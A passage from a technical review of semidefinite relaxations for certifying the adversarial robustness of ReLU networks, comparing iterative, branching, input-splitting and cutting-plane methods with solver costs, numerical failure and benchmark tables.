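Using one sum for a whole layer also loses information. For example, two always-active neurons might have inputs 1 + x and 1 − x, where x lies between −1 and 1. The x terms cancel in the sum, so the constraint only requires the two outputs to add up to 2. Both outputs can then stay at 1 while x varies. Separate constraints for each neuron would exclude this and would also be linear.

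A layer with no always-active neurons gets no new constraint, because q_i is then the constant δ_i. In the last layer, without such neurons, the constraint applies only to the variance of the score, which is the single-direction condition of Luo, Bai and Peng that Lan and colleagues reject as too weak. Lan and colleagues say that always-active neurons generally exist for each test input, but they do not report how many each layer had or how the gain depended on that number.

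The condition fails in the earlier example with six neurons and a disc of inputs, where no neuron is always active. In the false solution, each opposite pair of outputs has the same sum in every run, so the total is always about 2.12 and its variance is zero. This solution satisfies the new constraint, so the bound does not move towards the true value of 2.

### Raising the bound in steps

To handle the last layer's constraint, the iterative method sets a target δ for the score and solves a convex auxiliary problem:

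minimise the average of (q_{L−1} − δ)² + α Σ_i (q_i − δ_i)²,

subject to the constraints of the layer relaxation, an average of δ_i for each earlier q_i, and an average of at least δ for q_{L−1}. The sum runs over the earlier layers, and the experiments set the weight α to 100,000. The problem is convex because the average of a square is linear in P_i.

Let A be the minimum. If A is zero, some mixture has the score δ in every run, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise it raises the target to δ + √A and solves the problem again. The first target is the bound from the layer relaxation, without the constant c_0.

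For the neuron with input in [−4, 1], maximising the output z means minimising −z. The base relaxation gives −25/24, while the true minimum is −1. With −25/24 as the target, the true run x = z = 1 minimises the auxiliary objective, and A = (1/24)². The new target is −25/24 + 1/24 = −1, so one step reaches the exact answer. The triangle inequality gives the same answer without iteration.

Stopping early is safe if the solver is exact. Let τ = γ − c_0 be the true worst-case score without its constant, and suppose that δ ≤ τ. The worst true run then satisfies every constraint of the auxiliary problem and has an objective value of (τ − δ)². The minimum A is therefore at most (τ − δ)², so δ + √A ≤ τ and the new target is still a valid lower bound. The same argument applies to every later step.

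The algorithm reports the average of q_{L−1} at the solution, plus c_0, instead of the target. This bound is also valid, because the average of (q_{L−1} − δ)² is at least the square of the average of q_{L−1} − δ, so the average of q_{L−1} is at most δ + √A. The next target, which the algorithm already computes, is therefore always at least as good as the reported bound.

Solver error is a more serious concern because the square root amplifies small errors. If the solver returns 10⁻⁸ for a hidden-layer term whose true value is zero, the weight α turns this into 10⁻³, and the square root raises the target by about 0.03. Once the target exceeds τ, the auxiliary problem excludes the true worst run, and later steps cannot correct this. Lan and colleagues set the stopping tolerance to zero, which could let such errors accumulate until the bound becomes positive. Taking a lower bound on A from the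 solver's dual problem would reduce this risk, but they do not mention doing this.

Lan and colleagues prove in Theorem 5 that, with exact solves, the targets converge to the optimum of the nonconvex relaxation. That optimum can still lie below γ, as in the six-neuron example. The number of steps was finite in their experiments, but they have no formula for an upper bound on it.

### One direction per neuron

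The branching method is aimed at γ itself. Consider a neuron with weights w, bias b and output z. Its ReLU equation is

z² − z(wᵀx + b) = 0.

Lan and colleagues prove that the matrix of the quadratic part has at most one negative eigenvalue. The eigenvector is easy to compute. If R = √(1 + ‖w‖²), the negative eigenvalue is −(R − 1)/2, and its eigenvector gives a multiple of

t = wᵀx + (R − 1)z.

The direction therefore depends only on the neuron's weights. The method needs one direction per neuron, while the secant method may need one for every variable in the network.

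The negative eigenvalue matters because it limits how far the averages can stray from a true run. Let z̄ and s̄ be the average output and average ReLU slack, and rescale t so that its eigenvector has length 1. The ReLU equation then gives

z̄ s̄ ≤ ((R − 1)/2) × (variance of t).

If t has zero variance for every neuron, each product z̄ s̄ is zero. The averages then satisfy every ReLU equation and correspond to an actual run of the network, so the bound is exact even if the lifted matrices have higher rank. For the 6×100 digit network, 500 directions are enough.

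Zero variance is again a nonconvex condition, so the method replaces it with a single secant. If t lies between l and u and s is the average of t², the cut is

s ≤ (l + u)t̄ − lu, where t̄ is the average of t.

Lan and colleagues prove that adding these cuts never loosens the layer relaxation, and they describe the result as tighter. But they compute l and u from the bounds on the individual activations, and with those values the cuts add nothing, because the squared bounds on the activations already imply them, just as they imply the squared bound on a neuron's input when its range comes from interval arithmetic. If the relaxation is solved exactly, any improvement must therefore come from branching.

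### Splitting the range of t

The algorithm keeps a list of open problems, each with its own ranges for the quantities t, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the open problem with the lowest bound. If this bound is positive, the network is safe.
2. Find the neuron with the largest value of (R − 1)/2 times the variance of t.
3. Split that neuron's range of t at its midpoint and solve the relaxation for each half.
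4. Add both halves to the list, leaving out any that are infeasible.

Halving the range reduces the largest variance the secant allows by a factor of four. For the neuron with input in [−4, 1], weight 1 and output in [0, 1], the unscaled quantity t = x + 0.41z runs from −4 to 1.41. At an average input of 0, the layer relaxation allows an average output of up to 0.8. After a split at −1.29, an average input of 0 is possible only in the upper half, where the limit falls to about 0.56.

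The midpoint is not always the best place to split. On a true run, t increases with the neuron's input, so splitting t at −1.29 is the same as splitting the input at −1.29, and the neuron is still unstable in the upper half. Branching methods for linear relaxations instead split at an input of zero, which makes the neuron linear on both sides (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026). A midpoint split can also leave the current solution feasible in one half, and then the bound does not improve. Lan and colleagues choose the midpoint because it minimises the total area between the secants and the parabola, and leave the best choice of neuron to split to future work.

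The gap goes to zero only in the limit. If every t has a range of width h, the inequality above limits z̄ s̄ to (R − 1)h²/8 for each neuron. As h shrinks, the averages approach a true run and the bound approaches γ. But halving the range of all 500 neurons in 6×100 once could create 2⁵⁰⁰ problems. Theorem 3 guarantees that the bound stays between the layer relaxation's bound and γ, but it doesn't give the number of splits needed for a given improvement.

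### What the two methods certified

Both papers used the first 100 test images and activation bounds from the verifier VeriNet. CF-3×20 is a small network for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. The last column repeats the 2022 paper's results for product constraints. That paper used interval arithmetic on the two 8×1024 networks and symbolic propagation on the others.

| Network | ε | Attack accuracy | Layer relaxation | Iterative method | Branching method | Product constraints |
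|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| MLP-LP | 0.1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 91% | 75% | 83% | 80% | 90% |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 86% | 35% | 47% | 47% | 70% (radius unclear) |
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 93% | not given |
| 8×1024-0.1 | 0.1 | 89% | 83% | 86% | not run | 82% |
| 8×1024-0.3 | 0.3 | 34% | 28% | 33% | not run | 26% |
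| CF-3×20 | 2/255 | 20% | 17% | 18% | 18% | not given |

The layer relaxation left 16 points open on 6×100. Product constraints closed 15 of them, the iterative method 8 and the branching method 5. On 9×100, the two 2023 methods each closed 12 of 51 points. On a smaller network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the iterative method also did better than the layer relaxation at every radius from 0.01 to 0.09, and it reached the attack accuracy at several of them.

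Lan and colleagues write that the iterative method always gives a tighter bound than product constraints, because its problems can also include those constraints. The experiments did not include them, so the claim does not apply to the table, where product constraints do better on 6×100.

The next table gives solver times in seconds per image. The layer relaxation appears twice because each paper reports its own time for it.

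| Network | Layer relaxation, iterative paper | Iterative method | Iterations per image | Time per iteration | Layer relaxation, branching paper | Branching method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 1,866 | 2,471 | 0.1 | 319 | 2,036 | 2,161 |
| MLP-LP | 145 | 203 | 0.3 | 37 | 260 | 284 |
| MLP-SDP | 6,643 | 10,612 | 0.2 | 1,547 | 6,643 | 6,800 |
| 6×100 | 1,414 | 3,749 | 0.5 | 276 | 1,034 | 1,379 |
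| 9×100 | 446 | 625 | 2.8 | 167 | 446 | 625 |
| 6×200 | 3,180 | 5,597 | 0.5 | 4,776 | 3,180 | 3,875 |
| 8×1024-0.1 | 1,883 | 2,509 | 0.1 | 636 | not run | not run |
| 8×1024-0.3 | 404 | 817 | 0.2 | 106 | not run | not run |
| CF-3×20 | 3,663 | 4,264 | 0.7 | 241 | 3,663 | 5,315 |

Most of the average iteration counts are below one because the iterative method runs only when the layer relaxation fails. On 6×100, it failed for about a quarter of the images, so those images needed about two iterations each. One iteration raised the bound by 15% to 53% on average, depending on the network.

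The reported times contain several inconsistencies. On 9×100, the two papers report identical accuracy and times (625 seconds) for two different algorithms, which may be a copying error. On the same network, the layer relaxation's 446 seconds plus 2.8 iterations of 167 seconds come to about 914 seconds, well above the reported total. On 6×100, the same calculation gives about 1,550 seconds, far below the reported 3,749.

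The branching paper gives no branch counts. On 6×100, branching added an average of 345 seconds per image. If all of it went to the quarter of images that the layer relaxation had not certified, each of those received about 1,400 seconds, only slightly more than the average time to solve the layer relaxation for one image. The search therefore probably made only a few splits per image.

### Splitting the input instead

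One can also split the set of permitted inputs, solve the relaxation on each part, and take the worst of the resulting bounds as the bound for the whole set. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that for one hidden layer this bound is never looser than the one from solving the relaxation on the whole set at once.

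They first ask how to divide one input's range into a fixed number of pieces. Equal pieces are best in the sense that they minimise an upper limit on the total variance of the inputs:

(1/4) Σ_k (largest width of input k's range in any part)².

This limit explains why input splitting works better for inputs with few dimensions than for images. If an image has 784 pixels with equal ranges, halving the range of one pixel lowers the limit by only about 0.1%. The limit also measures variation in the inputs, not the error in the safety measure.

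*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this work, chooses which input to split by minimising a worst-case bound on the relaxation error. For one hidden layer and a small input set, this bound is approximately proportional to the largest absolute value that any input can take. The paper therefore recommends halving the range of the input that can reach that value (Theorem 20).

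The recommended split does not improve the theorem's overall worst-case limit. It lowers the limit on one part but leaves it unchanged on the other, and the worse part determines the result. The rule also ignores the width of a range. It would split an input between 9.9 and 10 before one between −1 and 1, although halving the narrower range would barely change the relaxation.

Anderson and colleagues tested the rule on a network with one hidden layer and 30 inputs, trained on breast cancer data. At some settings, the branched semidefinite relaxation certified about 20 percentage points more of the 15 test inputs than the branched linear relaxations did, a difference of three inputs. As printed, their algorithm keeps only the part with the worse bound after each split and discards the other, even if that part is also uncertified. It can therefore declare a network safe without checking the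 whole input set. The branching method avoids this by keeping every uncertified part on its list.

### One more split or one more batch of cuts

The methods enlarge the semidefinite program by very different amounts. For 6×100, before removing inactive neurons, the additions are:

| Method | Constraints added to one problem | Problems to solve next |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative method, one step | 5 | 1 |
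| Branching method, one split | 500 in total, however many splits | 2 |
| Product constraints, first 10% | 35,400 | 1 |

The 5 comes from Lan and colleagues' constraint counts for the auxiliary problem, which has one more constraint per hidden layer than the layer relaxation.

A first split and a first batch of product constraints take roughly comparable solver time. The split requires two new solves, each about as long as the layer relaxation. One or two batches of product constraints increased the layer relaxation's time by between half and three quarters on 6×100 and 9×100. Splits need no extra memory if the solver handles one part at a time, and different machines can solve the parts in parallel. A batch of cuts makes a single problem larger, so it needs more memory.

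However, a split improves the bound only for the part of the problem it divides, and that part is certified only when the bounds on both halves are positive, whereas a batch of cuts tightens the whole problem at once. On 6×100, each additional certificate took about 1.9 hours of extra solver time with the branching method and about 8 hours with the iterative method. Product constraints took 1.7 hours, but with looser bounds from interval arithmetic, which left more images still to certify. The figure for branching is uncertain because the two papers' times for the layer relaxation on this network differ by 380 seconds per image, more than the 345 seconds that branching added.

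Neither 2023 paper combined its method with product constraints. A combined method could add a batch of cuts first, then split only the images that remain uncertified. On 6×100, product constraints already certify 90% of images and the attack accuracy is 91%, so splitting could certify at most one more image. 9×100 would be the more useful test.

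## Matrix size, solver time and numerical failure

Adding a batch of cuts can greatly increase the time and memory a solver needs, even though the lifted matrix stays the same size. Most of the solver times reported so far come from interior-point methods, which usually take a few dozen steps and solve a large system of linear equations at each step. The size of that system depends on the number of cuts and on the form in which the solver receives the problem.

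### What one interior-point step computes

In primal form, a semidefinite program is

minimise tr(CX), subject to tr(A_j X) = b_j for j = 1, …, m, and X ⪰ 0.

Here tr(CX) is the sum of the products of matching entries of C and X. Adding a nonnegative slack variable turns an inequality into an equation that fits this form. The dual problem has one multiplier y_j per equation and requires the matrix S = C − Σ_j y_j A_j to be positive semidefinite.

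At the optimum, XS = 0. An interior-point method aims instead for XS = tI, where I is the identity matrix and t is a positive number that shrinks from step to step. Both matrices stay positive definite, meaning that all their eigenvalues are positive. In each step, the solver linearises the equations for X, y and S and eliminates the changes in X and S. This leaves m equations for the changes in the multipliers, with coefficients

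M_ij = tr(A_i X A_j S⁻¹).

If X has n rows, factorising X and S takes time proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n². Factorising M, which has m rows, takes time proportional to m³ and memory proportional to m², and each added inequality makes M larger.

The solver can also take the same relaxation in dual form, where the free entries of the lifted matrix are ordinary unknowns. The linear system then has one row per free entry, up to n(n + 1)/2, however many inequalities there are. Neighbouring matrices in the layer relaxation can share unknowns, so this form needs no equations to make their overlapping entries agree.

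*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham et al., 2020) says that for a network with n activations, interior-point methods need time that scales as n⁶ and memory that scales as n⁴, or about 10 petabytes for 10,000 activations. These figures match the dual form, which has about n²/2 unknowns. But the base relaxation has at most four constraints per hidden neuron, so in primal form M would have about 40,000 rows for the same network and take up about 13 GB.

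Pairwise product constraints remove the dual form's advantage because their number also grows with n². If every entry of the 1,285-row matrix for the 6×100 digit network must be nonnegative, even the dual form has 826,000 unknowns and needs about 5.5 terabytes of memory.

### Two layers of 100 neurons

For two adjacent layers of 100 neurons, the matrix has 201 rows and 20,301 distinct entries, all free except the corner, which equals 1. The full product set of Lan and colleagues has 49,800 inequalities, of which 30,000 involve both layers and 19,800 involve only one. Taking 20% of the adjacent-layer products gives 6,000 inequalities, because each of the 100 neurons has three cuts for each of 20 activations.

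The table counts only these inequalities and assumes the solver stores every coefficient in eight bytes. The last column compares the work of factorising the two systems.

| Products added | Inequalities | Primal form | Dual form | Primal work ÷ dual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of adjacent-layer products | 6,000 | 0.3 GB | 3.3 GB | 0.03 |
| All adjacent-layer products | 30,000 | 7.2 GB | 3.3 GB | 3.2 |
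| Full set | 49,800 | 20 GB | 3.3 GB | 15 |

The primal form is smaller until the problem includes about two thirds of the adjacent-layer products. Beyond that, there are more constraints than free entries, and the dual form is smaller. The layer relaxation's own constraints change the comparison only a little. There are about 600 for these two layers, and the primal form also has 5,150 agreement equations for each layer shared with another matrix.

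Pixels make the problem far larger. On 6×100, the matrix for the pixels and the first hidden layer has 885 rows and about 392,000 distinct entries, so the dual form needs about 1.2 TB of memory. The full product set for this matrix would need about 6 TB in primal form. With 20% of the adjacent-layer products, the whole network gets 70,800 cuts, which take 40 GB if stored densely. The coefficients shared by cuts on different small matrices are zero, and leaving them out reduces the total to about 19 GB. Lan and colleagues used a machine with 128 GB of memory, so the experiment may have been possible only with a fraction of the products.

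The operation count for a dense factorisation predicts solver time poorly. On 6×100, the cuts raise the number of rows in primal form from about 24,000 to 95,000, which would make a dense factorisation about 60 times slower. Measured solver time rose by only 74%, so this factorisation cannot have dominated it.

### Interior-point vanishing

An interior-point method works best if the problem has a strictly feasible point, which is a positive definite matrix that satisfies every constraint, with slack in each inequality. Ueda and colleagues found that the room for such points shrinks rapidly as networks get deeper. They call the loss of strictly feasible points interior-point vanishing.

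An inactive neuron shows what goes wrong. If both bounds on its output z are zero, the squared bound requires P[z²] ≤ 0. Every feasible matrix then has a zero on its diagonal, so none is positive definite. The multipliers also misbehave. For any η > 0, the identity

η − z = (1/(4η))(−z²) + (√η − z/(2√η))²

proves z ≤ η from the squared bound. But the multiplier 1/(4η) grows without limit as η shrinks. Proving z ≤ 10⁻⁶ takes a multiplier of 250,000, and no finite multiplier proves z ≤ 0. A solver that pursues the exact answer therefore produces ever larger numbers, until rounding errors dominate.

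The primal and dual optimal values are equal here even when no strictly feasible point exists, because the feasible set is nonempty and bounded. Ueda and colleagues warn that the values may differ in that case, but they also prove that the lifted matrix is bounded, which rules out such a gap. Without a strictly feasible point, the danger is that no finite multipliers reach the common value.

They measured the room by computing the largest λ for which some feasible matrix has all its eigenvalues at or above λ. Their networks had 20 neurons per layer, and they shrank the images to 5×5 pixels so they could calculate with 512-bit numbers. On digit images, the average λ fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ with two layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight. With ten or more layers, the computed averages were slightly negative. The true value cannot be negative, because any run of the network gives a feasible matrix with no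 negative eigenvalue. The experiment therefore shows that the room shrinks below the numerical error, but it doesn't show that the room disappears.

Their two theoretical explanations are less convincing. The first is that a fast bound calculation can miss inactive neurons, and that a single inactive neuron removes all strictly feasible points. But the proof requires a computed upper bound of zero, and preprocessing already removes every neuron with such a bound. A missed neuron has a positive computed bound, so the proof does not apply to it. The second explanation is a theorem that puts an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue when some neuron has small weights and a small bias. This limit is positive unless the weights and bias are all zero, so it cannot show that strict feasibility fails.

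They also tested one problem on each of four networks from earlier verification work, obtained values of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, −1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and −1.8 × 10⁻⁴, and concluded that the phenomenon affects all four networks. The two positive values are larger than the average for the two-layer networks, which had strictly feasible points. The negative values show that the error in ordinary precision was as large as the quantity being measured.

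### Which added constraints remove the room

Adding equations can remove every strictly feasible point, regardless of network depth. The paired equations in Brown and colleagues' formulation do this even for a single neuron, because they force the variance of a linear expression to be zero, which gives the lifted matrix a zero eigenvalue. Substituting the slack variables out of the matrix removes these equations.

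This substitution is a simple case of facial reduction, which rewrites a problem using a smaller matrix so that strictly feasible points exist. Ueda and colleagues did not try the general procedure because it requires solving more semidefinite programs, which can also be unstable.

A pair of opposite inequalities has a similar effect. For an always-active neuron, the layer relaxation requires both z ≥ x and z ≤ x, which leaves no slack in either. This may be one reason the layer relaxation failed at smaller depths than the base relaxation in the experiments below. Writing the pair as the single equation z = x avoids the problem.

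Ueda and colleagues did not test product constraints, but the harm these constraints can do is limited. The average of vvᵀ over runs from the whole input set satisfies every valid inequality, and does so strictly unless the inequality is an equality on every run. This average matrix is also positive definite unless some linear combination of the activations is constant over the input set. When neither exception applies, the matrix is strictly feasible and no valid cut can remove it.

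Stable neurons are the main exception. An always-active neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and an inactive neuron always outputs zero. In a network with such neurons, tighter cuts can push the lifted matrix closer to having a zero eigenvalue. Substituting these neurons out before adding product constraints should make the solver more reliable, although doing so for always-active neurons disturbs the split into small matrices.

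### Remedies and failure rates

Numerical failure usually appears in solver output as a gap between the primal and dual objectives that does not close. Ueda and colleagues counted a problem as solved if this gap fell below 10⁻⁶. They tested full-size digit images on networks with 20 neurons per layer, with 50 problems at each depth, using the solver SDPA in ordinary precision. They avoided MOSEK, which Lan and colleagues had used, because its tolerances allow small constraint violations. In one case, its solution violated the equality constraints by about 10⁻⁵.

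They compared the two existing relaxations with five remedies:

- Allow an error of up to 0.01 in each ReLU equation.
- Remove the bounds on all hidden layers.
- Replace ReLU with a region that also allows slightly negative outputs, bounded by a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01.
- Rescale the lifted matrix by the activations' upper bounds.
- Rescale the weights so that no neuron has very small ones.

| Layers | Base relaxation | Layer relaxation | ReLU error allowed | Hidden bounds removed | Leaky ReLU | Either rescaling |
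|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 88% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the hidden bounds solved 88% of the problems on which the base relaxation had failed. Rescaling barely helped, which suggests that poor scaling is not the main cause of the failures.

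All the remedies except rescaling loosen the relaxation. Allowing errors in the ReLU equations loosened the bound considerably, while removing the hidden bounds seemed to have little effect. However, Ueda and colleagues averaged the loss of tightness only over problems that every method solved, and almost all of those came from networks with eight layers or fewer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the deep networks for which they recommend the remedy.

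### Following the multipliers with a first-order method

A verifier does not need the exact optimum, because imperfect multipliers can still give a valid bound. For any constant β and any multipliers with the permitted signs, the certificate identity for the safety measure f becomes

f − β − (sum of multiplier × constraint) = vᵀQv.

An exact certificate requires Q to have no negative eigenvalue. If its smallest eigenvalue is instead −η, with η > 0, then vᵀQv is at least −η‖v‖². If R² is an upper limit on ‖v‖² over all true runs, it follows that

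f ≥ β − ηR².

Dathathri and colleagues improve a bound of this kind directly. In each step, their method adjusts the multipliers using an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm finds this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Each multiplication takes about as much work as one or two forward and backward passes through the network. The program never stores the matrix, so memory grows in proportion to the number of activations. Every step produces a valid bound if the program computes the eigenvalue accurately.

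This method made the base relaxation usable on convolutional networks with about 10,000 activations. On an adversarially trained digit network at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 0.4% for linear programming, and accuracy under attack was 95.2%. On a colour-image network with the same architecture at ε = 2/255, certified accuracy was 39.6%, compared with 5.8% for linear programming, and accuracy under attack was 53.0%. The method took up to 150,000 steps, and a convolutional problem took at most about three hours on one graphics processor.

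Stopping the first-order method early loosens the bound. On ten images for MLP-Adv, its bounds were on average 0.10 worse than those from an interior-point solver. The gap between the interior-point bounds and the attack results averaged 0.80, so the relaxation itself loosened the bounds more than early stopping did. In other experiments, convergence appears to have been a serious problem. Lan and colleagues list results from Batten and colleagues in which the first-order method certified no images on the 6×100 or 9×100 networks. For MLP-SDP they list 64% of images certified, while Dathathri and colleagues report 85.2% on a larger set of images.

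Product constraints would need little extra memory in this method. Each cut adds one multiplier, so the 49,800 cuts for two layers of 100 neurons would take about 0.4 MB instead of 20 GB. The weight matrix already links every pair of neurons in adjacent fully connected layers, so adjacent-layer cuts would at most roughly double the work of a multiplication. In a convolutional layer, most pairs are not linked, so computing products for all pairs would take much more computation.

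The number of steps is harder to predict. Dathathri and colleagues had to reduce the step size tenfold for the ReLU multipliers on fully connected networks because the bound was very sensitive to them. They did not test product constraints, which could add thousands of multipliers and slow convergence further. Starting from the old multipliers, with the multipliers for the new cuts set to zero, at least ensures that the best bound found is no worse than before.

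### Storing the matrix as a thin factor

Chiu and Zhang (2022), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, apply the factorisation behind the two-column method to the base relaxation. They write P = UUᵀ but add columns to U as needed, and ten columns were enough in their experiments.

Here too, the certificate has to come from the multipliers, because the problem is nonconvex. The algorithm takes them from a general nonlinear solver, sets any negative inequality multipliers to zero, and computes β − ηR². If η is too large, the corresponding eigenvector gives a direction for improving the solution, so the algorithm adds a column to U and continues. Chiu and Zhang prove that the multipliers are unique if no neuron sits exactly at the corner of its ReLU. The multipliers at a global optimum of high enough rank then certify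 the relaxation's exact value. Guaranteeing that the algorithm reaches such an optimum may require a rank of about √n, far more than the algorithm needed in practice.

Their experiments also show the effect of adding one squared bound per hidden neuron. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the number of certified images out of 1,000, with the time per image in brackets.

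| Training | ε | Survived the attack | Without hidden bounds | With hidden bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.15 | 626 | 366 (125 s) | 484 (127 s) |
| Against a linear relaxation | 0.15 | 727 | 597 (132 s) | 672 (120 s) |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 401 | 127 (154 s) | 267 (229 s) |

For perturbations limited in total Euclidean size instead of per pixel, the added bounds made the method between 1.4 and 7.5 times slower.

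Removing the hidden bounds is the most successful remedy for interior-point vanishing, but these results show that it weakens certification. Even with two hidden layers, removing them lost between 75 and 140 certificates per 1,000 images in the table. With nine hidden layers, the relaxation went from tighter than linear programming to looser when the bounds were removed.

Large numbers of product constraints would be harder for this method to handle. For two layers of 100 neurons, a ten-column factor has about 2,000 entries. If more than 2,000 of the 49,800 inequalities hold with equality, their gradients cannot all be linearly independent. The multipliers may then no longer be unique, which causes the same difficulty as in the two-column method. Chiu and Zhang's guarantee is for the version without hidden bounds, so it does not cover these cuts. The formula β − ηR² still gives a valid bound,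 but it may be too weak to certify the image.

### Making the bound hold despite rounding

Any solver's output can go through the same final check:

1. Set negative multipliers on inequalities to zero.
2. Recompute the matrix Q from the network's weights, the activation bounds and the multipliers.
3. Find a number η ≥ 0 such that no eigenvalue of Q is below −η.
4. Compute R² from the activation bounds, and accept the certificate only if β − ηR² is positive.

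Small errors can matter because they are multiplied by R². If the 1,284 activations of 6×100 are each rescaled to [−1, 1], R² can be 1,285. An eigenvalue of −10⁻⁶ then lowers the bound by only about 0.001, but one of −10⁻³ lowers it by about 1.3, enough to lose many certificates.

In the third step, Lanczos approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so stopping it early can make η too small and the bound too high. Dathathri and colleagues therefore use Lanczos during the search but compute all the eigenvalues for the final bound. On one convolutional network, the full computation took five minutes, compared with about 0.1 seconds for Lanczos, and changed the bound by 0.14 on average. A change that large could turn a positive bound negative.

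The full calculation still uses ordinary floating-point numbers. For a matrix with 1,285 rows and a largest eigenvalue of 1,000, the standard error estimate is roughly 10⁻¹⁰, and multiplying by R² gives an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the bound. Subtracting a generous margin covers this in practice. For a strict proof, the program must bound every rounding error as it forms Q and β and factorises Q + ηI. It must also round the activation bounds outwards, since a lower bound that is slightly too high can make a constraint false on a real run.

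Added cuts change the entries of Q but not its size, so they barely slow this check. The check also works on multipliers from a solve that did not converge. A solver can miss Ueda and colleagues' target of 10⁻⁶ and still return multipliers that prove a positive bound, so their failure rates do not show how many certificates were lost.

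## Spending the same time on other methods

With product constraints, the semidefinite solver took about 55 minutes per image on the 6×100 network. A verifier can instead spend that time branching, which means splitting the problem into cases, and compute a faster but looser bound for each case. The leading verifiers do this and also use cuts. For attacks limited in Euclidean norm, recent work builds a semidefinite argument into the fast bound.

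### Bound propagation with cuts

Bound propagation works backwards from the safety measure, which is linear in the last layer's outputs:

1. For each unstable neuron whose output has a positive coefficient, replace the ReLU with a line below its graph, αx, where α lies between 0 and 1. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper edge from the triangle inequality.
2. Substitute the layer's weights and biases, which makes the bound linear in the previous layer's outputs.
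3. Repeat until the bound is linear in the pixels. If each pixel can move by ε, the minimum is the value at the clean image minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

Every choice of slopes α gives a valid bound, so a graphics processor can tighten the bound by adjusting α with gradient ascent. With the same bounds on each neuron, the result is never tighter than the linear programming bound. The method therefore relies on branching for a network like 6×100, where linear programming certifies 21% of images.

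Zhang, Wang and colleagues added linear cuts to this procedure to make GCP-CROWN, described in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022). Each unstable neuron has an indicator a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and the relaxation allows any value from 0 to 1. A cut r ≤ 0 can combine inputs, outputs and indicators from any layers. As in a semidefinite certificate, each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0, and the method adds βr to the safety measure. A product constraint can't be added this way because the linear relaxation has no variable for the product.

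A mixed-integer programming solver generates the cuts on the CPU, with its own branching turned off, while the GPU does the branching. On one colour-image network, the cuts reduced the average number of branches per problem from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 seconds to 4. Without the cuts, three of the 100 problems reached the one-hour limit, which accounts for most of the 118-second average.

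Mixed-integer solvers are too slow for large networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduced BICCOS, which takes its cuts from finished branches instead. If the verifier has proved safety when neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, any remaining violation must have at least one of them active, which gives the cut a_1 + a_3 ≥ 1. Unlike a redundant constraint in the sense used so far, this cut removes true runs of the network, but only runs that the verifier has already proved safe.

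This cut adds nothing within the same search tree, since every remaining branch already has one of the two neurons active. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten it by undoing the splits that improved the bound least and checking whether the case is still safe. If the case is safe with only neuron 3 made inactive, the cut becomes a_3 ≥ 1, which can tighten branches that have not yet split neuron 3. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another.

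The table compares certified accuracy on seven convolutional networks with that of the first-order semidefinite solver of Dathathri and colleagues at the same radius. The radius is 0.3 on the digit network and 2/255 on the others. The average time per image is in brackets.

| Network | Attack accuracy | First-order semidefinite solver | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 76.5% | 43.4% (over 20 h) | 72.0% (20 s) | 75.5% (13 s) |
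| Colour, CNN-A-Adv | 50.0% | 39.6% (over 25 h) | 48.5% (10 s) | 49.0% (4 s) |
| Colour, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5% | 40.0% (over 25 h) | 48.5% (6 s) | 48.5% (2 s) |
| Colour, CNN-A-Mix | 53.0% | 39.6% (over 25 h) | 47.5% (29 s) | 48.5% (10 s) |
| Colour, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5% | 47.8% (over 25 h) | 55.5% (12 s) | 56.0% (5 s) |
| Colour, CNN-B-Adv | 65.0% | 32.8% (over 25 h) | 48.5% (58 s) | 54.5% (18 s) |
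| Colour, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5% | 46.0% (over 25 h) | 59.0% (22 s) | 62.0% (10 s) |

GCP-CROWN and BICCOS are complete, meaning they would settle every problem given enough time, but here they had 200 seconds. The semidefinite solver solved the base relaxation without branching or product constraints, so the table does not show what cuts would have added. It also ran on different images, since most of its percentages are impossible with the 200 images per network used for the other two methods. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which reaches 32 points on the digit network.

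Both kinds of cuts are now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. It placed first of 13 tools in the July 2026 competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. All entrants ran on rented machines of equal cost, and α,β-CROWN used one with an A10G graphics processor. The rules limit each set of problems to six hours, which averages 216 seconds per image for a set of 100. The semidefinite solves on 6×100 took about 15 times as long per image.

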